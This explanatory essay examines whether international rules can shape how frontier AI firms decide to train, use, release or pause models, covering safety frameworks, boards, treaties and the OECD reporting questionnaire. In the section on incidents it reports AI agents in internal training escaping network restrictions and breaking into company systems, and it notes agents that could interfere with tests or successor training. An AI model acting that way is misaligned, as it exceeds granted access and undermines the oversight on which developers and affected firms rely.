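# International oversight of AI safety and decision-making inside AI firms

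## Who decides about AI safety, and who makes the international rules

International oversight of AI safety is the joint effort by several states to limit the dangers of advanced AI through means such as treaties, summit pledges, technical standards and international bodies. Scholars call the full set of these arrangements for one issue an international regime. Most of what states have agreed on AI concerns their own conduct or the properties of AI systems. But frontier developers, the handful of companies that train frontier models (models at or near the most capable level of their time), make most of the choices that determine how dangerous a system is. Amodei (2026), who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and of the societies that govern it.

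### One model's path through a firm

A developer usually makes the first safety decision about a model before training it, by deciding how much dangerous ability is too much. Developers record this in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the firm tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sorts hacking ability into three tiers. A model can reach the top tier by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The developer sets these thresholds and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a threshold for AI research ability that a model would have crossed by automating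 the work of an entry-level researcher. It kept a much higher threshold, which a model would cross by compressing two years of AI progress into one.

The next decision is whether to approve the training run. For a large run, this has always been a commercial decision, because the run ties up a great deal of computing power. It is now also a safety decision, because models can do damage while still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a firm should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success). Ideally, the document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration and was still working out the framework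 at the time.

Once the model works, the firm decides whether its own staff may use it. This internal use can start long before the public sees anything, and its scale may surprise outsiders. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, doing research and engineering at any one time. An agent with an employee's access could interfere with the training of its successor or with the tests meant to catch its faults. Written rules cover internal use less thoroughly than release. OpenAI applies the risk process in its governance framework to models it has released, but to internal models only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

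Developers have to judge whether to accept what test results seem to show. OpenAI concedes that a high score does not by itself establish that a model has crossed a threshold, and that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, so it makes what it calls a holistic judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records a cautious one. After further tests, the firm concluded that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed there, and that release would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) judged on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the entry-level researcher threshold, but admitted that ruling out that it had reached the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the firm removed that threshold. Williams and Freund report that it did so partly because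 the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Every developer that marks its own tests has this problem, and Anthropic's description of it seems candid.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes release as a choice of whether, how and under what conditions to make a system available, so a firm can also release a system to only a few customers or with some abilities blocked. The decision depends mainly on residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. If OpenAI finds this risk too high, its policy is to hold the model back until it has added more safeguards. If it finds the risk acceptable, it writes down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

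When something goes wrong, staff must also decide whether it counts as an incident, how serious it is, and whether to tell anyone outside the firm. At OpenAI, a response team investigates first, and the firm then works out whether any law obliges it to report. The first classification matters because nobody can report an incident that the firm has not yet recognised as one. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Can Say No?* how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

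The last decision is whether to pause, either by stopping a training run or by holding back a release. Anthropic's early safety framework implied that the firm would pause if its safeguards were not ready, although an escape clause let it loosen them if competitors did not match them. The firm dropped the commitment in February 2026 and clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. It did so on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a halt to the general release of new advanced models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the pause would last six weeks, and longer if the firm was not satisfied by January. Anthropic itself chose both to drop the commitment and to pause nine months later.

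### Who takes part, and what a board can know

Research staff build the model and usually see odd behaviour first. A safety team designs the tests, interprets the results and recommends safeguards. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the large go/no-go decisions are then made by chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and officers in charge of the safety framework. The division of labour in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the firm's older and broader safety policy, is probably a fair guide to the general pattern. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions, though the board does not normally make the release decision itself.

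Outsiders often cannot tell which bodies inside an AI company make its safety decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a low mark on this point because the company's framework described three stages (plan, evaluate and mitigate, decide) but left out which bodies do the deciding.

Shareholders usually elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Some directors may be independent, meaning they hold no management post and have no material tie to the firm or its managers. The company's charter, its founding document, partly determines what directors may do and for whose benefit. ("Charter" can also mean the written mandate of a board committee or an audit team.) Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This gives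 directors legal room to put safety ahead of revenue but doesn't specify when they should.

Shareholders and lenders rarely have a say on a particular model, but their money affects how much a delay costs. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A firm with such commitments needs revenue on schedule, regardless of who sits on its board.

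A board can read the safety framework, the test reports and the safety team's recommendation, question the people who wrote them, and hire its own advisers. But it depends on executives who know more than it does and who may have stronger reasons to go ahead with a release, which economists call a principal–agent problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then, someone has already chosen which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, and the board may never discuss those choices. In the OpenAI case, the engineers themselves took about two months to understand what they had seen, so even a diligent board could hardly have known sooner.

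The growing use of AI inside the firms makes this harder. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. AI agents also filter and summarise test findings. A board paper on how the firm's agents behave is therefore likely to rest on material that almost no human has looked at. People still make the go/no-go decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues expect firms to start delegating some of them soon. They cite Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

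Even a well-informed and cautious board can't slow down its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) rests on this point, arguing that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. The argument is convenient for a company that would rather not pause, but it is also the standard case for international rules in any industry where caution costs money.

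### From treaty to firm

International rules take several legal forms, few of which bind companies. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that ratify it, but it does not normally put duties on firms. Soft law means written international commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations, codes of conduct and summit pledges. Technical standards, published by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), set out in detail how to do something. Firms may ignore them unless a law, a regulator or a large customer requires compliance. OpenAI, for instance, names ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, among the influences on its approach. Companies must obey national law, which legislatures pass and courts and regulators can enforce. European Union regulations fall between international and national law, since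 they bind companies in every member state without a separate national statute.

Suppose states agreed that no developer may release a model above some threshold without an outside review. Their governents would negotiate and sign a treaty, and each state would then ratify it, often with its parliament's consent. Next, each legislature would pass a statute turning the state's promise into a duty for companies, with a penalty for breaking it. In some countries courts can apply a ratified treaty directly, but if the treaty places the duty on states, someone still has to spell out what companies must do. A regulator would then define what counts as a review, who may carry it out, and how long it may take. Each firm's lawyers would work out which company in the group owes the duty, and someone would rewrite the release procedure so that no executive could approve a release without the review.

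The rule can weaken at each of these steps. A state with a leading developer may decline to ratify, a legislature may narrow the duty, and a regulator may lack the staff to check compliance. The firm may set up the required committee but make decisions as before, which organisation scholars call decoupling.

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet a Californian statute and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the EU code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks "for EU purposes". Responsibility for complying with a law therefore falls to a particular legal entity, and the people who make decisions about a model may or may not work there.

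International rules can also begin without a treaty. In banking, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, the Basel Committee brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions to write common standards. Bank regulation stays largely national, and the standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. With AI, some rules have started with firms and then passed into law. Williams and Freund note that the developers' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The advantage is that the laws require things firms already know how to do, but it also means that the firms had a large influence on what counts as a normal safety process.

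Soft law can also apply directly to companies rather than through states. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published an account of how it was keeping voluntary commitments from earlier summits. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a questionnaire in which developers answer questions about their own procedures, including whether they use incident reports to identify risks. One published answer is "yes". The question concerns the inside of the firm, which most treaties do not reach, but a one-word answer gives outsiders nothing to check. Governments use similar tools at home. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a White House accord that the heads of US frontier developers signed in September 2026, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves that its text calls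 "morally binding".

Amodei writes that safety depends in part on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. For now, it depends mostly on whether they are willing. Whether international rules can require them to do so depends on whether the rules can reach a firm's decision process: who decides, on what information, by what steps, and who can stop the decision. A rule reaches that process if it covers how the decision is made, binds the firm, allows outsiders to check compliance, and can change the outcome. Can international rules do that for decisions to train, use, release or pause a frontier model? And who inside the firm would need the information and standing to say no for such a rule to work?

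## The argument that international rules stop at the firm's door

A sceptic would say that international rules cannot influence a firm's decisions at all. On this view, governments can agree on what AI systems may do, but they cannot affect how a safety team, a chief executive and a board deal with one another. The argument draws on international law, politics and the sociology of organisations, and some parts of it are much stronger than others. Judging it first requires a clearer idea of what it would mean for a rule to influence a decision.

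### Four tests for a rule

A rule reaches a firm's decision process if it passes four tests. It must address the process itself, not only the resulting model. It must bind the firm, so that managers can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. People outside the firm must be able to check compliance. The rule must also be able to change the outcome, so that the firm sometimes withholds or delays a model it would otherwise have released. These are working tests, not an established taxonomy, and a rule can pass each of them to varying degrees.

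Existing arrangements often pass only some tests. The OECD's questionnaire for AI developers addresses the process, but it binds nobody and gives outsiders little to check. Anthropic's safety framework addresses the process in detail and could well change an outcome, but the company can rewrite it and has done so.

What a rule targets also matters. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it intervenes. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and leave the method to the firm. Technology-based rules prescribe the equipment or method. Management-based rules intervene earlier, at the planning stage, and require the firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them. They often also require the firm to follow the plan and keep records.

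Food safety is their main example. In the 1990s US regulators began requiring meat and fish processors to write a hazard plan, under a system called HACCP. A processor has to find the points in production where it can stop contamination, set a limit for each, monitor them, and decide in advance what to do when something exceeds its limit. The firm chooses the limits and methods, and an inspector checks that the plan is adequate and that the firm follows it.

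A slightly finer division is useful for AI companies, because a firm can have careful written procedures for managing risk and still let one person make the final decision.

| What the rule governs | Example for a frontier developer | How a bad decision could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The system | No released model may give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon | The firm's tests miss the ability and users find it later |
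| The management process | The firm must test for listed risks and write down its reasoning before release | Managers read the findings and overrule them |
| The organisational structure | The firm must have a safety committee with independent members | The committee meets but never sees the worrying results |
| The single decision | Nobody may release a model above a set threshold unless the committee agrees in writing | Managers class the model as below the threshold |

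Some of the design choices Coglianese and Lazer discuss come close to the distinction between structures and single decisions, though they do not treat the two as separate targets. For instance, US regulators review a fish processor's plan only after the firm has started using it, while Canadian regulators must approve the plan first. Prior approval lets the regulator influence what the firm does next as well as review what it has done.

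Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that management-based rules make most sense when regulators can't easily measure the result they care about and when firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single technical fix would suit them all. They argue that AI meets both conditions. They consider AI as a whole, from film recommendations to self-driving cars, so their argument relies heavily on the differences among firms. Frontier developers are few and build rather similar systems, so the case for applying such rules to them depends more on the speed of change and the limits of safety tests, which give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

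### Two thought experiments

Suppose two firms release identical models. One firm's safety team recommended release, while the other's objected and the chief executive overruled it. A rule that covers only the models would treat the two firms alike, and in one sense it should, because the models are equally dangerous. But if tests can miss problems, the team's objection may be the best available evidence that they did. The firm that overruled its team will also face the same choice with its next, more capable model. A regulator who knew about the objection would have good reason to look more closely at that firm.

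A rule on the management process could reveal the difference by requiring firms to record safety teams' objections and the reasons for overruling them. It wouldn't have to forbid overruling, since safety teams can be wrong and a ban would hand them the decision. But objections need to reach someone with the power to stop the release and some independence from the person who wants it.

Suppose a firm has a safety committee with independent, expert members, full minutes and written authority to block a release. The committee sees only what the chief executive passes on, which is only reassuring information. An inspector who checked the membership, attendance and votes would find nothing wrong. The rule that created the committee binds the firm, and outsiders can verify full compliance, but the rule can't change the outcome in the cases that matter because the committee never hears of them.

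The rule specifies who decides but not what information they receive. A rule on structure therefore also has to specify which reports go directly to the committee and whom its members may question. Anyone checking compliance has to find out what the committee did not see, which is much harder than reading its minutes.

### The sceptic's argument

With the tests in place, the argument runs as follows.

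1. Treaties bind states, and frontier developers are companies.
2. The states that host the leading developers will not accept international duties on how those companies make decisions, or will not pass such duties on to them.
3. Outsiders can verify chips and data centres, but a decision process leaves them little to verify.
4. Firms can set up whatever structure a rule requires and go on deciding as before.
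5. Firms change faster than treaties do.

Therefore international rules stop at the firm's door.

The premises concern four tests, and a rule has to pass all of them. The two about treaties and host states concern whether a rule can bind the firm. The one about verification concerns whether outsiders can check it, and the one about empty structures concerns whether it can change the outcome. The premise that firms change faster than treaties concerns whether a rule still addresses the way the firm makes decisions. One complete failure would be enough for the sceptic, so a defender of international rules has to show that each problem is only partial.

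### Treaties bind states

This is right as a general statement of the law, since international law mostly regulates companies indirectly, by obliging states to regulate them. In *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*, Vázquez (2005) explains why that is hard to change. If states created duties that applied directly to companies and were effectively enforced, they would lose control over compliance, which he expects them to resist strongly. Without effective enforcement, companies would probably ignore the duties, which would help nobody and harm international law.

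Some international rules do apply directly to companies. Polackova Van der Ploeg, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, points out that certain investment treaties impose strict duties on investors, including some related to human rights. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed needs a sponsoring state and a contract with an international authority. Bernaz (2020) suggests borrowing from that system for a future treaty on business and human rights, with direct duties for companies and residual liability for states. In both cases the company wants something from the international system, either protection for its investment or permission to mine. A frontier AI developer currently needs nothing comparable, so these exceptions show that direct duties are legally possible, but not that they are likely for AI.

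States may not be the only enforcers. *Enforcing International Law Against Corporations* (Parella, 2024) looks at enforcement by stakeholders, the people and organisations with an interest in a company. For example, a large customer or investor could insist that a developer follow an international norm on safety reviews even if no state had turned the norm into law. The effect would depend on whether the customer cares more about the review than about getting the model early.

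But the sceptic's legal point has a more basic weakness, because indirect regulation may be enough. A treaty can oblige states to impose almost any requirement on their companies that national law allows, including a committee, a reporting line or a waiting period before release. The duty may weaken at each extra step between treaty and firm, but these steps don't limit what it can cover. The legal point is therefore a serious objection only if states are unwilling to regulate this way, which is a political question.

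### Whether the host states would agree

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the present political economy of AI makes binding coordination on many aspects of it "close to impossible". The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to do so by international agreement. At the time of writing, it preferred to shield them from regulation altogether. China, they argue, cannot accept verification that would give third parties access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Countries without frontier developers worry about losing access to the technology, so they are less willing to support strict rules. At the UN, the search for consensus tends to weaken proposals.

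Regulators are also short of money and expertise. Chatham House compares an industry estimate of $527 billion for capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU allocated to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, began with £100 million over two years. The comparison somewhat overstates regulators' disadvantage, because inspecting a data centre costs far less than building one. But regulators need to hire people whom developers also want, and their smaller budgets make that harder.

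Wilkinson and colleagues themselves give the main reason to doubt that the deadlock is permanent. They think a serious AI crisis could break it, as the Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new banking rules. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for any one government to block them. They don't claim that the results are reliably good, and they treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. In their cases, post-crisis rules worked best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already existed. These few famous cases suggest that it is too strong to say states will never agree, though they can't establish how often a crisis produces rules.

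Turbov (2026) is more optimistic. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, he argues that the focus on rivalry between the US and China leads Western policymakers to overlook a network of forums already taking shape. These forums align on using AI to solve shared problems and do not insist on uniform regulation. This cooperation is real but loose, and it's hard to see how it would oblige a developer to let a safety committee block a release.

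Political support may also depend on exactly what a rule requires. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the Chinese objection as being to outsiders seeing weights and training processes. An inspector checking whether a committee received a test report needs the report and the minutes, but not the weights. China might find that easier to accept, though it might also consider the test reports secret. Such inspections would not address the American objection, which is to constraining the industry at all. The Chatham House analysis dates from March 2026, before that autumn's talks between the two countries on AI, so its account of their positions may be somewhat out of date.

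### Checking a decision from outside

A large data centre is hard to hide because it takes up land, draws a great deal of power and uses advanced chips that only a few companies make. A decision inside a firm is easier to hide, since the only record may be minutes the firm wrote itself. Chatham House similarly complains that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions on AI development where outsiders can't see them.

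Food inspectors have long faced this problem, as Coglianese and Lazer report. The US Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year, and each visit covered a single product line. About half the time the line wasn't running, so the inspector just read the paperwork. For all other days, inspectors had to rely on the firm's own records. A firm also had little reason to list a hazard that inspectors were unlikely to spot, particularly if it would be expensive to fix. The rules were meant to draw on the firm's expert knowledge of its own risks, but that knowledge also made it easy for the firm to hide a hazard.

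More inspectors did not solve this. The US Department of Agriculture kept staff in every meat and poultry plant it regulated, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its hazard plan, not whether the plan was adequate. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. A government could make the same mistake with AI by choosing on-site inspectors who can follow a checklist but can't assess a developer's safety argument.

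Food still seems to have become safer. After the rules came in, the department found Salmonella less often in the meat it sampled, by roughly 10 to 60 per cent depending on the product. The combined incidence of illness from seven bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after comparisons don't control for other causes, but they are some evidence that a management-based rule can do some good even when the checking is poor. The analogy with AI is limited because there is no test of whether a firm's release decisions are sound that is comparable to a laboratory test for Salmonella.

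The sceptic's contrast with chips is also less helpful than it first appears. An inspector who counts chips learns how much computing power a firm has, but not whether anyone objected to how the firm used it. A decision about a frontier model usually leaves more evidence than a set of minutes, including dated test results, drafts of the risk report, internal messages and several witnesses. Coglianese and Lazer mention penalties for falsifying data and protection for whistleblowers as ways to make such evidence more trustworthy.

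An AI regulator would also have only a handful of frontier developers to oversee, whereas one US rule on chemical safety covered more than 25,000 facilities. An inspectorate could therefore examine every major release. With enough access, it could probably establish whether a report existed on a certain date, who received it and whether anyone objected in writing. It would have much more trouble establishing whether the recipients read the report, or whether two executives had settled the matter beforehand.

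### Structures that exist on paper

The classic account of decoupling is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argue that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because society regards them as proper. Having them brings legitimacy, and with it money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the work. When the procedures get in the way of the work, as they often do, organisations keep the formal structure but let people do the job as they see fit. Goals become vague and data on results tend to disappear. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they write. Inspection becomes a ceremony that outsiders join, since accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often prefer to take an organisation's credentials at face value.

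Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people inside and outside the organisation mostly assume that everyone else is acting in good faith, and that assumption keeps things running. It is also one reason decoupling is hard to detect, since an inspector looking for fraud may find only people who believe that somebody else is checking.

Meyer and Rowan expect organisations to depend on appearances in this way when their technology is uncertain and their output is hard to appraise, and they include research and development units among their examples. Frontier developers' safety work fits that description well. Because their products face a demanding market, developers learn quickly whether a model sells, but they get much weaker feedback on whether their safety process works, which makes that process easier to neglect.

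Coglianese and Lazer add an explanation based on incentives. In their model, a firm first decides whether to study its risks and make a plan, and then whether to carry the plan out. It will carry out the plan if it gains by doing so, or if it loses less than the penalty it expects for planning and then doing nothing. It will make the plan in the first place if, after counting the cost of planning, it expects to gain overall or to lose less than the penalty it expects for not planning. They think firms would most often lose money at both stages, so the regulator has to enforce both.

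Enforcing only the later stage can backfire, as one of their examples shows. Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that a study of its operations will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study will reveal an improvement that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million. The expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not doing the study. A developer that must pause once its tests reveal a dangerous ability has a similar reason not to test too thoroughly. This incentive was part of Anthropic's reason for dropping its entry-level researcher threshold.

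Field research suggests that decoupling, the separation of policy from practice, is common but varies widely. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded without central coordination, the decoupling was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. The two cases probably need different remedies, since penalties may deter deliberate decoupling but do less about the unplanned kind.

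Outside pressure appears to narrow the gap. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Firms that had committed themselves to self-regulation were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. The second finding is slightly at odds with Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which expected penalties are the main reason firms comply, although firms that volunteer without a threat may simply be more willing. Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through. So self-regulation under close watch seems to work best for the firms that need it least. It also requires a regulator to do the watching, which again raises the question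 of whether the host state is willing.

An organisation can also follow its policy faithfully while the policy fails to achieve its purpose, a kind of decoupling that no compliance check would catch. Bromley and Powell (2012) describe this gap between means and ends in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, which reconsiders decoupling for a period in which organisations face growing pressure to do what their policies say. A developer could hold every required meeting, read every report and still release a dangerous model because its tests measured the wrong thing.

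### Slow treaties and fast firms

The EU spent years negotiating its AI Act and finalised it in 2024. Anthropic dropped its researcher threshold within weeks of finding it hard to apply. An international rule that relied on that threshold would have stopped working immediately.

Ferreras (2025), a sociologist who studies how firms govern themselves, concludes from this difference in speed that regulating AI from the outside is "unhelpful at best". In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, she argues that industry insiders know much more about AI than regulators and know it much sooner, so companies have extraordinary latitude before a rule takes effect. She would instead give workers their own chamber beside the shareholders' board, with a veto over the firm's main strategic decisions. She wants this chamber to have legal force, and firms would not create it unless the law made them. Her argument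 is therefore a case against rules on AI systems but for a rule on the structure of the firm.

Coglianese and Crum reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. A duty to keep looking for risks, unlike a fixed technical limit, does not require the regulator to know in advance which outcomes to prohibit. A rule that the head of safety must be able to take an objection to the board would have made as much sense for the models of 2023 as for those of 2026. The sceptic's point about speed is therefore much stronger against technical thresholds than against rules about decisions, though it applies a little to those too. AI agents at some developers already filter and summarise test findings, so a rule that assumes people have read the evidence is starting to go out of date.

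General wording helps a rule last, but Coglianese and Lazer note that if a planning duty is too vague, inspectors can't judge compliance consistently and firms can exploit the ambiguity. If it is too detailed, they add, it loses the flexibility that was its main attraction. US food regulators have tried to avoid both problems by combining a general binding duty with detailed, non-binding guidance. An international version might pair a short treaty obligation with guidance that a technical body could revise without reopening the treaty.

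Even so, answering the point about speed with broad duties makes the problem of decoupling worse. A duty to "maintain an independent safety function" would survive any change in technology, but almost any arrangement would satisfy it. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight firms may "go through the motions", and they want regulators or third parties to audit what firms do. Rules precise enough to check easily will need frequent revision, while a rule that can stand for ten years will need inspectors with enough expertise and authority to decide whether a firm is taking it seriously.

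### How much of the argument survives

Only the premise about treaties is legal. It is normally correct, but states can agree otherwise, and they can regulate companies through national law anyway. The premise that host states are unwilling is political. The evidence for it was strong in early 2026, but a crisis or a change of government could quickly weaken it. The claims about verification, decoupling and speed are factual, and each is a matter of degree. Most of the evidence on them comes from food, chemicals and air pollution, so it is only a rough guide to a handful of AI companies.

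If only the legal premise held, international rules would have to be enacted through national legislation, which would delay them and perhaps weaken them. If the host states also refused to cooperate, a binding worldwide rule would be impossible. That would leave soft law, pressure from customers and investors, and the rules of whichever countries a developer wants to sell in. If the states cooperated and only the factual problems remained, a rule could require the firm to have a committee, ensure that reports go directly to it, and keep records. Inspectors could check all of that, but they still couldn't be sure that the committee had weighed a particular release on its merits.

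The sceptic's full conclusion is too strong, but a weaker one holds. International rules cannot alone determine a decision to train or release a model. At most they can shape the conditions under which people in the firm make that decision, and only if a state enforces the rules and someone inside the firm has the information and independence to object. This limit is more serious for AI than for food. A hazard plan that prevents most contamination is a success because the harm is spread over many meals. With frontier models, much of the danger may lie in one or two releases, so a rule that improved nearly every decision could still leave much of the danger in place.

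## What international AI agreements ask of firms today

Several international agreements on AI already touch on how companies govern themselves. Under the four tests, the agreement with the most legal force contains almost nothing about who makes decisions inside a firm, while the one that covers this in the most detail is not binding.

### A treaty that leaves companies to governments

The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation of 46 European states, calls its Framework Convention on AI the first legally binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is not yet in force, and the Council says it will take effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial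 Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, of which only the European Union had ratified. The EU is not a Council member, so the treaty still needs all three member ratifications. The signatories include the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China.

Article 3(1)(b) obliges a state to address the risks that private actors create with AI, in a way that fits the convention's purpose. A state can apply the convention's principles to companies, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. The EU says it will use its AI Act to apply the principles to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. That list doesn't include training a model, and none of the three declarations mentions how a company makes decisions. A government that hosts frontier developers could probably ratify the convention without regulating their release decisions.

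### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are addressed directly to companies. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies had agreed to them by then, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

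Clause VI of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, covers internal governance. Firms commit to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources. The clause does not specify which roles these are, whether any should be independent of management, or whether anyone may stop a release, so a firm could arguably comply by assigning every role to its chief executive.

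Clause IV is more demanding, because it concerns the outcome. Firms should go on developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk is below thresholds they have set in advance. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise to stop depends on the firm's own judgment, because the firm sets the thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and decides whether the risk is below them.

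The introduction weakens the promise further, since it allows a firm's approach to all eight clauses to evolve as long as the firm publishes its reasons. Anthropic could argue that it was using this freedom in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. A critic could answer that clause IV is a commitment about outcomes, and that explaining a change isn't the same as keeping the promise. Both readings seem partly defensible, and nobody has the authority under the commitments to choose between them.

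The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and outsiders can easily check whether a firm has done so. Checking clause VI is much harder. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum when the text was new, goes through the clauses to see which companies already complied. Its only remark on clause VI is "Too meta to evaluate". Firms also promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but they may withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments, which could in principle learn things that are withheld from the public.

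According to the same commentary, the commitments regrettably contain nothing on internal use. That is mostly right, although clause I does call for firms to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". Britain's AI Security Institute later took up clause VI at a follow-up meeting. One topic there was which internal governance processes companies were actually putting in place, according to the institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. Companies had already promised such processes, so the organisers apparently did not assume that outsiders knew what they were.

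### A questionnaire about who decides

The most detailed international text on decisions inside AI firms is a questionnaire that the OECD launched in February 2025. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring the voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that it adopted in 2023. The code, known as the Hiroshima code after the summit where the work began, lists eleven actions, one of which is to adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management.

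The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had one broad question about decision-making inside firms. Firms had to say how they had "embedded" AI risk management in their governance framework, and when they updated their policies. A firm could answer truthfully without naming anyone who makes decisions.

The OECD (2026) launched the second version, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, on 28 May. Its questions are far more direct, and close to those a regulator would want answered. A firm must describe how it decides to deploy a model, including who has authority to decide, what evidence they need and who must sign off. Another question covers which bodies only advise, which ones decide, and who has final accountability. Firms may also describe when staff must bring an incident to senior leadership.

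The questions still leave gaps. The one about authority covers only deployment, so a firm can answer it without explaining who approves a training run. The governance questions also leave out what happens when managers overrule a safety team's objection. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) had recommended in January that reports cover decision-making authority, escalation, board oversight and the independence of safety teams from product teams and commercial pressure. Firms can report the first three in the new governance section, but it has no question on the independence of safety teams.

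The OECD confirms that the firm is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it does not assess the substance of the answers. It can remove a firm from its public list for failing to report for over a year, knowingly giving wrong information or acting inconsistently with its own report. Removal might embarrass a company that sells to cautious customers, but someone would first have to discover that the company's conduct did not match its report, and the OECD does not look for such mismatches.

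### One firm's answers

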